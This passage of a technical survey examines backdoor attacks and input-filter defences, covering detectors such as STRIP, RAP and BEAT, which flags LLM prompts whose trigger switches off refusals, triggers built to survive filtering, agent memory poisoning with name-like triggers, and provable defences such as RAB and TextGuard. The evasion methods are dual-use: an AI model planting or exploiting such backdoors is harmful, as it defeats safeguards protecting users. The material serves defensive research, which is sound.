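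Yang, Lin and colleagues found it very hard to identify an existing word that had this effect on all clean texts, so they created one by using gradient descent to adjust only the embedding of a rare word.

Let d be the drop in the probability of the protected class when the word is inserted. For clean texts of that class, training minimises the average of

λ · max(0, a − d) + max(0, d − b),

where a and b are the smallest and largest acceptable drops, and λ is normally 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a drop of 0.04 costs 0.06, a drop of 0.2 costs nothing and a drop of 0.45 costs 0.15. The upper limit matters because a very disruptive word would also reduce the model's confidence in triggered texts.

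The defender then sets a threshold from the drops in probability on clean texts and flags any input with a smaller drop. With a threshold of 0.1, a review whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.75 passes, while one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98 is flagged.

Yang, Lin and colleagues compared RAP with STRIP and with ONION, the perplexity filter, at an FRR of about 1%. Averaging their results over three sets of reviews and two of online comments gives these FARs:

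| Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 24.8% | 19.2% | 0.04% |
| Inserted sentence | 34.6% | 98.2% | 0.3% |
| Rare word, with only its embedding poisoned | 45.8% | 19.7% | 2.1% |

RAP also needs only two predictions per text, while STRIP needs one for every copy. But the defender needs access to the model's embeddings.

RAP did less well in a later comparison. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested six attacks at an FRR of 5%, which should make triggers easier to catch. RAP's average FAR was 9.3% on short film reviews and 13.6% on longer ones, compared with 77.4% and 27.2% for STRIP. For the embedding attack on the longer reviews, RAP's FAR was 18.8%, up from 0.5% in the original study. Two researchers worked on both studies, so they knew the method well. RAP's success may depend heavily on the particular backdoored model or on how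 training the extra word turns out. On average, RAP was still clearly better than STRIP and ONION.

### BEAT: checking whether refusals disappear

Chat models need a different test. Some backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger, while it still refuses those that don't. The attacker has no fixed target class, because the answer depends on the request. In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a STRIP-like test on such a model by adding a harmless question about flying a kite to each prompt. The resulting changes in the model's output overlapped heavily between prompts with and without the trigger.

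BEAT checks for refusals, which stay the same across requests. The defender keeps a harmful request, the probe, that the model reliably refuses. BEAT joins the user's input to the probe and flags the input if the model no longer refuses. An input without a trigger leaves the refusal in place, even if the input is itself harmful, but a trigger switches off refusals for the whole prompt, including the probe. STRIP and RAP also rely on the trigger overriding the rest of the input, but they flag inputs whose answer doesn't change when the input is perturbed.

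BEAT only needs to send inputs to the model and read its replies. It collects ten replies to the probe in advance and ten to the probe with the user's input, and keeps the first ten words of each, where a refusal normally appears. A small language model turns these openings into vectors. BEAT then pairs each reply in one set with a reply in the other so that the average distance within the pairs is as small as possible, and uses that average as its score. Suppose two refusals are typically 0.1 apart, and a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.9 apart. If eight of the ten new replies comply, the score is (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/10 = 0.74, compared with about 0.1 for a harmless input.

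Yi, Huang and colleagues compared BEAT with three other detectors. One was ONION, adapted to flag prompts by their perplexity. Another deleted each word in turn, and the third translated the prompt into German and back. Both of these flagged prompts whose answers changed a lot, on the assumption that the edit had removed a trigger. At an FRR of 5%, the average FARs over two sets of harmful requests were:

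| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Perplexity | Deletion | Paraphrase | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (three models, three triggers) | 53% | 69% | 57% | 0% |
| Training on human preferences (five models) | 45% | 75% | 46% | 0% |

Deletion does badly partly because removing the key word from a harmful request can turn a refusal into an answer even without a trigger. BEAT's scores of zero come from 100 triggered prompts per test, so a small failure rate could have gone unnoticed. Yi, Huang and colleagues also used the test scores in setting the thresholds. When they set them from 100 separate harmless prompts instead, BEAT caught 99% to 100% of the triggers and wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of harmless prompts.

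Sampling the ten short replies took 0.67 seconds on a model with eight billion parameters. BEAT only detects backdoors that affect refusals. For example, a trigger that makes a coding model write insecure programs might not change how the model refuses the probe, in which case BEAT would miss it.

### Triggers that depend on the rest of the input

These tests fail if the trigger works only in combination with something else in the input. A source-class trigger, for example, works only on inputs from classes the attacker chose. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10 that made the model classify pictures from seven classes, including cats and aeroplanes, as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but succeeded on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending a triggered cat with another picture partly hides the cat features the trigger depends on, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean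 picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that the scores of clean and triggered pictures overlapped, and concluded that STRIP isn't effective against such triggers.

The STRIP paper leaves triggers that work only on certain classes of input out of its threat model, partly because an attacker interested in specific inputs might prefer adversarial examples. This is a weak reason to ignore them. An attacker who wants cars to misread stop signs can use a yellow square that works on every stop sign, and loses nothing if the square has no effect on other signs.

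BEAT worked better against a condition of this kind. In one test, the trigger switched off refusals only if the request also contained the word "key". BEAT still rated a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one 99.7% of the time, probably because it adds text without removing any, so both the trigger and "key" remained. However, joining two texts does change the sentence structure, and the figure fell to 93.7% when the trigger was itself a sentence structure. Using three probes instead of one raised it to 96.5%.

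A trigger made for one input is even harder to detect, because it may not work with any other content. Yang, Lin and colleagues argue that their analysis also covers triggers that vary from text to text, but they test only fixed ones in their main experiments. The closest evidence comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model without a backdoor to answer requests it would normally refuse. Yi, Huang and colleagues found that BEAT caught 84.7% of prompts with a suffix designed to work on many requests, but only 54.7% when each suffix was made for a single request.

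### Clean inputs that hardly change

The model's output for some clean inputs also changes very little when they are perturbed. When Gao, Xu and colleagues used a faint cartoon over the whole picture as the trigger, the lowest clean score was 0.0035 and the highest triggered score was 0.0024. The two groups didn't overlap, but a slightly more stable clean picture would have scored as low as a triggered one. With a different, mostly transparent trigger, the lowest clean score was 0.0040 and the highest triggered score was 0.0172, so no threshold could have separated the groups perfectly.

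A bold, simple sign may dominate every blend, and a review that calls a film dreadful in every sentence may still read as negative after losing most of its words. STRIP therefore probably raises most of its false alarms on the inputs that are easiest for the model to classify. Natural triggers also cause false alarms. If the word "tomatoes" changes a model's answer whatever the rest of the review says, a detector may reject a pizzeria review that nobody has tampered with.

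## Triggers designed to survive the filter

Most tests of input filters use triggers designed without a particular filter in mind. An attacker who expects a filter T can choose a trigger that T barely damages, or train the model to respond to the damaged version. The attack succeeds if F(T(x′)) = z, so the model only has to respond to what remains of the trigger after filtering. If T is random, the trigger has to work for most of T's possible outcomes.

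### Predictable filters

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, argue that a filter merely slows down an attacker who can predict what it does, because the attacker can design an input so that the trigger appears after filtering. Their example is a tokeniser, which always turns the same text into the same tokens, so an attacker can work out the tokens in advance and use a pattern in them as the trigger.

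One backdoor sits in a compiler, the program that translates a finished model into machine code. The compiled program compares each input with an exact pattern and overrides the model's output if they match. The network itself never learns the trigger. In an image, the pattern consists of differences of a single brightness level in a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, or 300 values across three colours. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100%, and the backdoor didn't change the output for any clean input.

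An exact pattern is fragile, and Clifford and colleagues concede that JPEG compression or random noise could disable this version. Suppose that after some very weak noise, each of the 300 values still has a 99% chance of fitting the pattern. The whole pattern then survives in only 0.99³⁰⁰ = 5% of pictures. Clifford and colleagues suggest making the trigger more redundant, but they didn't test this. A trained network usually accepts an approximate match, so a learned trigger can be much sturdier. (The black-and-white square in Li, Zhai and colleagues' tests survived noise that made the network misclassify most clean pictures.)

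A filter can hinder an attacker by discarding information or by adding randomness. JPEG compression discards information, but it gives the same result every time for the same image and settings, so an attacker can compress an image in advance and check what remains of the trigger. An attacker can't predict the random noise a filter will add to a particular image, but can still prepare for its typical effect.

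Clifford and colleagues also propose running the model on both the input and a copy with weak noise, and flagging the input if the two outputs are completely different. STRIP does the opposite, flagging inputs whose output hardly changes. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that their check doubles the computing time and catches only fragile triggers.

### Training on transformed triggers

ShrinkPad and Flip work against a patch because the network has learned it in one fixed position. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li and colleagues removed this weakness by randomly flipping, shrinking and shifting the poisoned pictures during training. These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10 with the strengthened triggers:

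| Trigger | Network | No filter | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | VGG-19 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Square | ResNet-34 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint square | VGG-19 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Faint square | ResNet-34 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Symmetric trigger | VGG-19 | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |
| Symmetric trigger | ResNet-34 | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.7% |

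Without this training, the four-pixel ShrinkPad had cut all these ASRs to below 5%. The only visible drawback of the training is that the symmetric trigger's ASR on unfiltered pictures fell, from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19. Li and colleagues had poisoned fewer pictures in that attack, which gave the network fewer chances to learn the trigger in all its positions. They don't report benign accuracy for the strengthened attacks, so it may have fallen too.

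The attacker in this test trained on exactly the filters that the user later applied, with the same maximum shrinkage of four pixels. That advantage may not hold against a slightly different filter. In Chen and colleagues' comparison for REFINE, ShrinkPad lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 13.7% for a patch trained to survive shifts and similar changes.

An attacker who doesn't expect a filter still has a reason to train this way, because a camera also shifts, resizes and distorts a sticker. When Li and colleagues printed a few CIFAR-10 pictures and photographed them from different distances, the strengthened trigger worked in every photograph and the ordinary one failed. Triggers meant for physical objects may therefore survive simple filters by accident.

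### A coarser pattern against blur

A blur removes fine detail, so the obvious way to survive it is to use a coarser pattern. Yang and colleagues tested this with the chessboard trigger from *Checkerboard*. In the basic attack on CIFAR-10, they added a chessboard with one-pixel squares to 20 of the 50,000 training pictures. All 20 belonged to the target class and kept their correct labels. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255, and its ASR without a filter was 95.7%.

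A three-pixel blur with σ = 1 leaves about 1% of this pattern's amplitude, or a tenth of a brightness level. It leaves 20% of a chessboard with two-pixel squares, or two levels. Yang and colleagues therefore switched to two-pixel squares and raised the number of poisoned pictures from 20 to 100. They also tried doubling the trigger's strength to 20 levels at test time, without changing the poisoned training pictures. The benign accuracies are for the models with the coarse trigger:

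| Filter | ASR, fine pattern | ASR, coarse pattern | ASR, coarse pattern at double strength | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, σ = 0.5 | 96.0% | 43.5% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Blur, σ = 1 | 0.7% | 70.8% | 99.8% | 93.1% |
| Blur, σ = 2 | 0.9% | 51.3% | 98.4% | 93.1% |
| Average of 3×3 pixels | 65.1% | 23.9% | 81.2% | 93.2% |
| Average of 5×5 pixels | 1.2% | 15.3% | 72.6% | 89.8% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.8% | 23.9% | 94.6% | 91.6% |
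| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 52.7% | 89.7% |

Doubling the strength of the fine pattern doesn't help it survive a blur with σ = 1. The ASR stays at 0.7%, because the blur still leaves only a fifth of a level. A plain average of 3×3 pixels is a worse defence against the fine pattern than the blur, although the two filters look similar. It leaves a ninth of the amplitude, about one level, and the ASR was still 65%.

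JPEG compression at quality 50 was the best filter in the table against the coarse pattern, which Yang and colleagues had designed to survive blurring. This suggests that a filter the attacker didn't plan for offers some protection. However, the compression also lowered benign accuracy by about five percentage points, and the trigger at double strength still worked about half the time.

The table probably covers users who filter their training pictures as well. A network trained only on sharp CIFAR-10 pictures would be unlikely to reach 89.8% accuracy on pictures blurred with a 5×5 average. The coarse pattern also worked better under a blur of σ = 1 than under the weaker σ = 0.5, which would be odd if the network had learned the sharp pattern. If the network did train on blurred pictures, the trigger only had to remain distinguishable after blurring. The attack is harder when a customer blurs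 only the inputs to a finished model, because the blurred trigger then has to resemble the sharp one the network learned. An attacker who supplies the finished model can get around this by training on blurred triggers, as Li and colleagues did with shifted ones.

Yang and colleagues also built a filter for a defender who knows the exact pattern. It measures how much of the one-pixel chessboard a picture contains and subtracts that amount. The ASR fell only to 50.0% on CIFAR-10, and it rose to 89.2% when the attacker doubled the trigger's strength. This is surprising because the formula cancels the trigger exactly unless some pixels are too dark or bright for the pattern to fit within the 0 to 255 range. Such pixels make the estimate slightly wrong for the whole picture, which may explain part of the result.

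On larger pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, the attack needed far more poisoned pictures. The fine pattern required 520 of the target class's 1,300 training pictures, and the coarse pattern required 650. After a blur with σ = 1, this raised the ASR from 12.5% to 55.6%, and to 84.4% with the trigger at 1.5 times its normal strength.

### Using compression as the trigger

People usually compress pictures before storing or sending them, and a faint trigger may not survive. Li and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* by passing all the pictures through the same compression software, both in training and afterwards. FTrojan, which hides a faint pattern among the picture's frequencies, had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 12.53% on CIFAR-10 with the network ResNet-18. A trigger that slightly warps the picture had an ASR of 77.6%.

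The figure for FTrojan is low because compression had damaged the trigger in the training pictures too, so the network hardly learned it. Compression may not work as well for a user who receives a finished model with a working FTrojan backdoor and compresses only the inputs.

Li and colleagues then designed a trigger that comes from the compression itself. Compression software can preserve some areas of a picture better than others, and they used a fixed pattern of better and worse quality as the trigger. The files open normally, and the differences are hard to see. With a neural network compressing the pictures, the ASR was 100% and benign accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 93.6% for a model without a backdoor. With JPEG 2000, a conventional format, the new trigger's ASR was 99.6%, compared with 12.4% for FTrojan.

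The attacker needs control over how the poisoned images are compressed, both in the training set and at test time. This is realistic if the user accepts already compressed image files from strangers, but not if only the user's own camera or software compresses the images.

A user can also recompress the files, which is a true input filter. Li and colleagues tested recompression on pictures of traffic signs with two versions of the trigger, one dividing the picture into 2 × 2 areas and the other into 8 × 8. They also trained a simple detector on examples of each version. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of triggered pictures it catches and the share of clean pictures it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

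| Trigger | ASR after JPEG, quality 50 | ASR after JPEG, quality 75 | ASR after JPEG, quality 90 | Balanced accuracy of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 areas | 79.6% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 8 × 8 areas | 73.3% | 88.9% | 96.6% | 71.0% |

The coarser version survived recompression better but was easier to detect. But the detector had seen examples of the attack, which a defender normally doesn't have. When Li and colleagues applied the detector for the 8 × 8 version to the 2 × 2 version, its balanced accuracy was only 60.5%.

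Blurring the test images left the attack success rate (ASR) at 98.7%. Adding noise left it at 100% but reduced benign accuracy to 86.9%. The high ASRs are unsurprising because the trigger is a difference in quality between large areas and doesn't depend on any single fine detail.

### Objects and natural features

Some triggers survive filtering because they resemble content the model needs. *Inject Once Survive Later* used an everyday object, such as a blue mug on the table, as the trigger for a robot-control model. The backdoor was built to survive further training by the user, with no preparation for filters. The average attack success rate was 95.3% without a filter, 87.5% after JPEG compression at quality 20, and 91.5% after the strongest noise tested.

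This ASR measures how much the trigger reduces the robot's success at its task. In one group of tasks, the backdoored model succeeded 95.6% of the time without the trigger and 2.0% with it. A clean model succeeded 96.9% and 96.2% of the time, so the ASR is

(1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 96.6%.

Under this ASR, a robot that fails counts as a successful attack, whether or not it does what the attacker intended. The filter did not raise the ASR by making the pictures unusable, since at the strongest settings the robot still succeeded about 91% of the time when the trigger was absent.

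Compression can't remove a mug used as a trigger without also removing the cup that the robot is supposed to pick up. A filter that rebuilds the image has the same problem, because it should restore ordinary objects. The Poké Ball sticker partly survived ODPure, which suggests this weakness is real.

In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an even less conspicuous trigger. The attacker can't change the training pictures and only mislabels a few. A generative network identifies a natural variation that some pictures already have, such as a certain background colour, and the attacker relabels the pictures in which it is strongest. At test time, the same network redraws a picture to include this feature.

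They applied several transformations to CIFAR-10 pictures before the backdoored model classified them:

| Transformation | Benign accuracy, test pictures only | ASR, test pictures only | Benign accuracy, training pictures too | ASR, training pictures too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 77.6% | 100% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Colour shift | 84.4% | 98.4% | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Fewer colour levels | 84.9% | 100% | 92.3% | 99.8% |
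| Shifting, rotating and similar | 84.2% | 99.9% | 91.8% | 100% |

Filtering only the test images reduced accuracy and gave essentially no protection against the backdoor. Filtering the training images as well restored accuracy, as it did for Qiu and colleagues, but the network still learned the backdoor.

The same trigger also got past STRIP. Xu and colleagues found similar entropies for clean and triggered pictures. They suggest that the trigger's feature also occurs in clean pictures, in varying strengths, so blending affects both kinds alike. Li and colleagues report a similar result for their compression trigger. Evidently, a trigger can survive a purifying filter without producing the stable output that STRIP is designed to detect, so the two defenses complement each other less well than expected.

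The attacker in *BadDet+* trained an object detector to recognise a trigger, a plain coloured square, at different sizes and positions. No JPEG setting lowered the ASR substantially without seriously damaging the detection of ordinary objects. The defender's best result against the misclassification attack was an ASR of over 60%, at quality 25. The detector also found up to 45% of the triggered objects under their true class, and it can report both classes for the same object, so a car might still react to a misclassified stop sign. *BadDet+* tested only JPEG and leaves blur, noise and diffusion models to later work.

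### Names, ordinary words and an emoji

Designing a trigger to survive one type of text filter can make it more vulnerable to another. A perplexity filter such as ONION removes words that don't fit, so triggers made of ordinary words are more likely to survive it. A paraphrasing filter replaces ordinary words with synonyms, so a trigger is more likely to survive if it is a string that a language model will copy unchanged.

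Triggers made of well-fitting words or of sentence structures solve the first problem, since ONION usually misses them. ImpNet's text trigger is an extreme case because it depends on the spacing between repetitions of a common word. No individual word looks suspicious, yet the pattern never occurs in Wikipedia. Clifford and colleagues didn't test it against text filters. ONION would be unlikely to delete the repeated word, but paraphrasing the text or deleting an unrelated word between the repetitions would almost certainly change the spacing and break the trigger.

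Names are the triggers most likely to survive paraphrasing, because replacing one person or company with another changes the meaning, so a good paraphrase has to keep them. *MemPoison* uses this against agents that remember earlier conversations. Such an agent's memory software already works somewhat like an input filter. It picks out information that seems important and often rewrites it before storing it, so a meaningless trigger tends to disappear.

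The attack in *MemPoison* uses a trigger that resembles a named entity, such as a person or organisation, which language models tend to copy exactly. It links the trigger to the false information in a single coherent statement, so that the software stores the two together. A later query containing the trigger then retrieves the false memory. The attack success rate was as high as 95%, and the paper reports that the attack remained effective against perplexity filtering and paraphrasing.

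This backdoor is in the agent's memory, and the language model's weights are unchanged. The ASR therefore depends partly on how the agent searches its memory, so we can't assume the same ASR for a poisoned classifier. The trigger should still survive paraphrasing there, because a paraphraser in front of a classifier also has to keep names. Masking every name would stop such a trigger but make the filter useless for any task that depends on who did what.

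An emoji can survive in a similar way. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* shows one paraphrase that kept the trigger emoji. One example can't establish how often this happens, but the study's ASR of 94.9% after paraphrasing suggests that its triggers often survived. A clean-up step could delete all emoji. This would do little harm to a business letter, but it could remove the clearest sign of the reviewer's opinion from a short film review.

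### What the attacker has to give up

Researchers can often measure how much harder an image backdoor is to plant when its trigger must survive a filter. Yang and colleagues' coarse chessboard is much harder for a model to learn than the fine one. With 20 poisoned pictures and no filter, the coarse chessboard had an ASR of 33.9%, compared with 95.7% for the fine one, so they used 100 pictures. That is still only 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. An attacker who can add 20 pictures to a public dataset can probably add 100, but poisoning half of an ImageNet class is much more demanding.

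The attacker can also make the trigger more visible only at test time. This removes part of the advantage the defender gets from choosing the filter after the attacker has planted the backdoor, because the attacker can still strengthen the trigger after learning which filter is in use. A trigger of 20 brightness levels is easier to see than one of 10, though this hardly matters if no person looks at the inputs.

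Other image attacks require more access. *BadDet+* changes the training procedure, and poisoned data alone proved unreliable for its purposes, even at high poisoning rates. The compression trigger works only if the attacker controls the compression. In Xu and colleagues' attack, the attacker has to redraw every input with a neural network and give that network the picture's true class, so the attack can't be carried out with a sticker on a real stop sign. The blue mug trigger requires none of this at test time, but the attacker had to poison the robot's model before its release.

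Text attackers can't make a trigger word stronger, but they can repeat it. ONION removed a single trigger word from 76% of film reviews. If it removed each of three copies independently with the same probability, at least one copy would survive in 1 − 0.76³ = 56% of texts. The measured attack success rate (ASR) for tweets with three trigger words was 52% to 53%. The copies aren't independent, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the calculation shows why repetition helps the attacker. Repetition also makes the text look stranger to a human reader.

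In text, the main drawback for the attacker is harder to quantify. A trigger that fits naturally into a sentence is more likely to occur in clean text, where it sets off the backdoor by accident and may reveal it. A trigger that is part of the meaning or structure restricts what the attacker can write, and rewriting a text to fit it can damage the meaning. A name avoids most of these problems, so among text triggers that survive filtering, it probably has the fewest drawbacks. However, there is less evidence for text than for images, because few studies measure the same attack before and after its designers adapted it to a filter.

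### How strong the adaptive tests are

An attacker who knows which fixed image transformation the user will apply can easily bypass it, although JPEG compression at a low quality setting resisted somewhat better than the others.

Filters that rebuild the image are harder to judge, because the papers that propose them often don't test an adaptive trigger, and attack papers mostly test their triggers against simple transformations. The REFINE, ODPure, BadActs and DBS papers did test attackers who knew the defense, although BadActs and DBS aren't strictly input filters. Only REFINE performed about as well against these attackers as against those who didn't know the defense. The other three did worse, but the attack on DBS also made the trigger much less reliable.

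REFINE was the only success out of four, and its test was weak because the attacker didn't directly train the trigger to survive the simulated filter. REFINE may well be hard to bypass, but showing that would take a stronger test.

A convincing test would give the attacker the filter's design, its training data, and everything else except its random choices. The attacker would train the trigger to survive many simulated versions of the filter and could strengthen the trigger at test time. The test would also measure how often the model returns the correct answer.

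## What can be proved about input filtering

A proof about a filter can cover every trigger of a certain kind, including ones nobody has thought of, while a test covers only the triggers tried. The proof must be sound, which REFINE's theorem apparently isn't, and its assumptions must fit the user's situation. Existing guarantees cover triggers that are small in a precise sense, or tasks with a simple mathematical structure. There is also a short argument that no filter can stop every trigger.

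### A trigger that is part of the meaning

The argument concerns semantic triggers, which are part of an input's ordinary meaning, such as a topic, an object or a natural word. It has three premises:

1. A useful filter preserves the features of an input that carry its meaning.
2. A semantic trigger is one of those features.
3. The backdoor responds to the feature in whatever form the filter passes it on.

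If the trigger is part of an input's meaning, a filter that preserves all the meaning also preserves the trigger, and the model gives the attacker's output. This assumes that the model responds to any version of the trigger with the same meaning. If the trigger is a blue mug and the network learned the exact outline of one mug, a filter that redraws the mug slightly differently may disable the backdoor. An attacker could presumably prevent this by training on many different mugs.

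A filter only needs to preserve the information the task uses. A film-review classifier needs the reviewer's opinion, but not the city where the film is set. If the trigger is any mention of Paris, a filter could remove it by shortening each review to one sentence about how much the reviewer liked the film. Let r(x) be the part of input x that determines the right answer. If the filtered input T(x) depends only on r(x), then the model F gives the same output F(T(x)) for any two reviews with the same r(x). Adding Paris to a review doesn't change r(x), so it can't change the answer, whatever backdoor F contains.

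This reply is correct, but it requires a capable filter. A filter that can reduce a review to the reviewer's opinion has already done most of the classification, so the user hardly needs the suspect model. The reply is more useful when the relevant facts are easy to extract but hard to judge, as in a tax filing.

A trigger may lie within the facts the model needs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a fraud-screening model from a dishonest company. In one version of the backdoor, a small change to the address, such as "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", makes the model approve a fraudulent filing. A filter that standardises addresses would probably stop this. In another version, the model approves every filing from people on a secret list, who don't have to add anything to their filings. Removing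 the names would help, but a person's income, employer and deductions might still identify them, and the model needs those to detect fraud.

For a general-purpose assistant, nobody knows r(x) in advance. The word "Paris" is irrelevant to whether a reviewer liked a film but essential to a question about train times to Paris. The argument therefore rules out a filter that preserves all meaning and stops all triggers, but not a filter for a narrow task that stops triggers irrelevant to that task.

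### Small changes to a picture

Randomness can provide a guarantee against triggers that change a picture only slightly. In randomised smoothing, a method developed against adversarial examples, the user adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common class and p₂ that of the runner-up. No change to the picture can alter the winner if its length is below

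R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28.

The formula holds for any classifier, so a customer can use it with a finished model. But the guarantee is very weak, because a model trained on sharp pictures loses accuracy with even a little noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels lowered the benign accuracy of Li, Zhai and colleagues' model by 14 percentage points. With that noise and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 12.8 levels. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by one level is invisible, but the change has a length of √3,072, or about 55 levels, which is more than R.

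The guarantee also ensures only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a malicious supplier can make the model wrong for a chosen picture and everything close to it, with no noticeable loss of average accuracy. The model then gives the attacker's answer for all the noisy copies.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, therefore add noise to the training data. The defender adds random noise to every training picture, trains a model, and repeats this many times with new noise. The models then vote on each input. If the attacker added a pattern δᵢ to training picture i, the guarantee holds as long as

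√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) < R,

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the length of the pattern and p₁ and p₂ are now the shares of the vote. If the attacker added the same pattern to r pictures, its length must be below R/√r. The vote on an input is then the same as if nobody had added the patterns to the training pictures.

For pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.64. If the attacker poisoned 100 pictures, the pattern's length must be below 0.064, enough to change one colour value of one pixel by 16 brightness levels. Yang and colleagues' faint chessboard has a length of up to 2.17 per picture and 9.7 across all 20 poisoned pictures. To cover it at the same vote shares, the noise would need a standard deviation of 7.6, more than seven times the full range from black to white. Networks trained on such pictures would learn very little, so the vote shares wouldn't stay at 0.9 and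 0.1.

Weber and colleagues prove that for any trigger that breaks their condition, there is a classifier with the same vote shares that changes its answer. Improving the bound would therefore require information about the network other than the vote shares.

RAB's guarantee covers the attacker's trigger patterns but not the false labels. If the attacker labelled 100 stop signs "speed limit", the comparison is with models trained on the same false labels but without the yellow squares. Weber and colleagues say that their method doesn't protect against an attacker who only changes labels. RAB also takes a lot of computation, since each vote requires another trained model, although they can calculate the result exactly for a simple classifier that compares an input with its nearest training examples. RAB changes an incoming picture only by adding a fixed amount of noise to each value, so that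 the picture resembles the training data. This improves accuracy, but the guarantee comes from the training.

### When the model gets used to the randomness

Many random filters come with no guarantee. They resize, shift or blur the picture at random and rely on the attacker not knowing the outcome. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) studied such filters as a defence against adversarial examples and found that most weren't random enough to stop even standard attacks. They also identified a trade-off in which a filter becomes less effective as the model learns to give the same answer whatever the filter's random choice.

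If a model F and a randomized filter T satisfy F(T(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every random choice in T, the filter doesn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't affect an attack either. Training the model on randomly transformed images restores the accuracy lost to the filter, and in doing so moves the model towards this case.

This result concerns adversarial examples and doesn't carry over directly to backdoors. An adversarial example exploits the model's ordinary way of recognising objects, whereas the model learns a backdoor separately. A model can therefore learn to recognise shifted objects without learning to recognise a shifted trigger, which is why ShrinkPad worked against an ordinary patch.

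### A small number of trigger words

Smoothing with Gaussian noise doesn't suit text, because the defender would have to add the noise to the word embeddings, and inserting a trigger word such as "cf" isn't a small change to an embedding. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead measures a trigger's size by the number of different words in it.

The method uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a word into a number, to assign every word in the vocabulary to one of m groups. The defender splits each training text into m lists of words, one per group, and gives every list the label of the whole text. The defender then trains m classifiers, each on the lists from one group. To classify a new text, the defender splits it the same way, has each classifier predict a label from its own group's list, and takes the majority vote.

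The word "cf" always goes into the same group, so it can corrupt only one classifier, no matter how many training texts contain it. The method also removes the original word order by sorting each list into a fixed order, so a sentence-structure trigger can work only through the words it adds, such as "when".

Suppose there are nine groups, and without the backdoor seven classifiers would call a film review negative and two would call it positive. A two-word trigger affects at most two groups. In the worst case, the classifiers for both groups switch from negative to positive, and the review is still classified as negative by 5 votes to 4.

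| Votes without the backdoor (negative to positive) | Worst case with two groups affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 7 to 2 | Negative |
| 7 to 2 | 5 to 4 | Negative |
| 6 to 3 | 4 to 5 | Positive |

In general, the vote tolerates as many trigger words as half the winner's lead, rounded down. For a vote of 7 to 2, that is (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5, so two words. (The full formula also has a term for ties, which can't occur with nine votes and two classes.)

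Pei and colleagues can guarantee a higher accuracy by considering all the test texts together than by finding the worst case for each text separately. Two trigger words affect the same two groups in every text, so the defender can try all 36 pairs of groups and count how many texts keep their correct label under the most harmful pair.

Using more groups allows the vote to tolerate more trigger words, but gives each classifier less of the text. The film reviews in Pei and colleagues' tests average 19 words, so with nine groups each classifier would get about two. They used three, five or seven groups to test the guarantee. With seven groups and two classes, the vote can tolerate three trigger words only if it is unanimous.

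TextGuard also proposes a more accurate version of its defence, which keeps the word order, lets every classifier read the whole test text and splits up only the words that look like possible triggers. This version does not have the guarantee. In one test on film reviews, an actual attack succeeded 17.5% of the time against TextGuard and more than 90% of the time against every other practical defence tested.

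The number of poisoned texts hardly affects TextGuard's guarantee, whereas RAB's guarantee shrinks with every poisoned picture. If the attacker also falsified labels, both methods leave them in the training data. TextGuard provides no guarantee against triggers such as a topic or a biblical style, because these can involve hundreds of words in all the groups.

Both methods require the defender to control the training, so they don't help a customer who receives a finished model. The customer could still split each text into groups of words, run the model on each group and count the outputs as votes. An inserted word would again change at most one vote, whatever the model does. However, a model trained on full sentences would have to judge a review from two words at a time, so the votes would often be wrong even without an attack. *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024), a paper on guarantees for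 smoothed language classifiers, describes provable protection against backdoors as relatively unexplored.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues leave the suspect model unchanged and avoid relying on its answer to the input the attacker may have prepared. They use random self-reduction, a computer science idea from the 1980s that replaces one query with several random queries, whose answers together give the answer to the original query.

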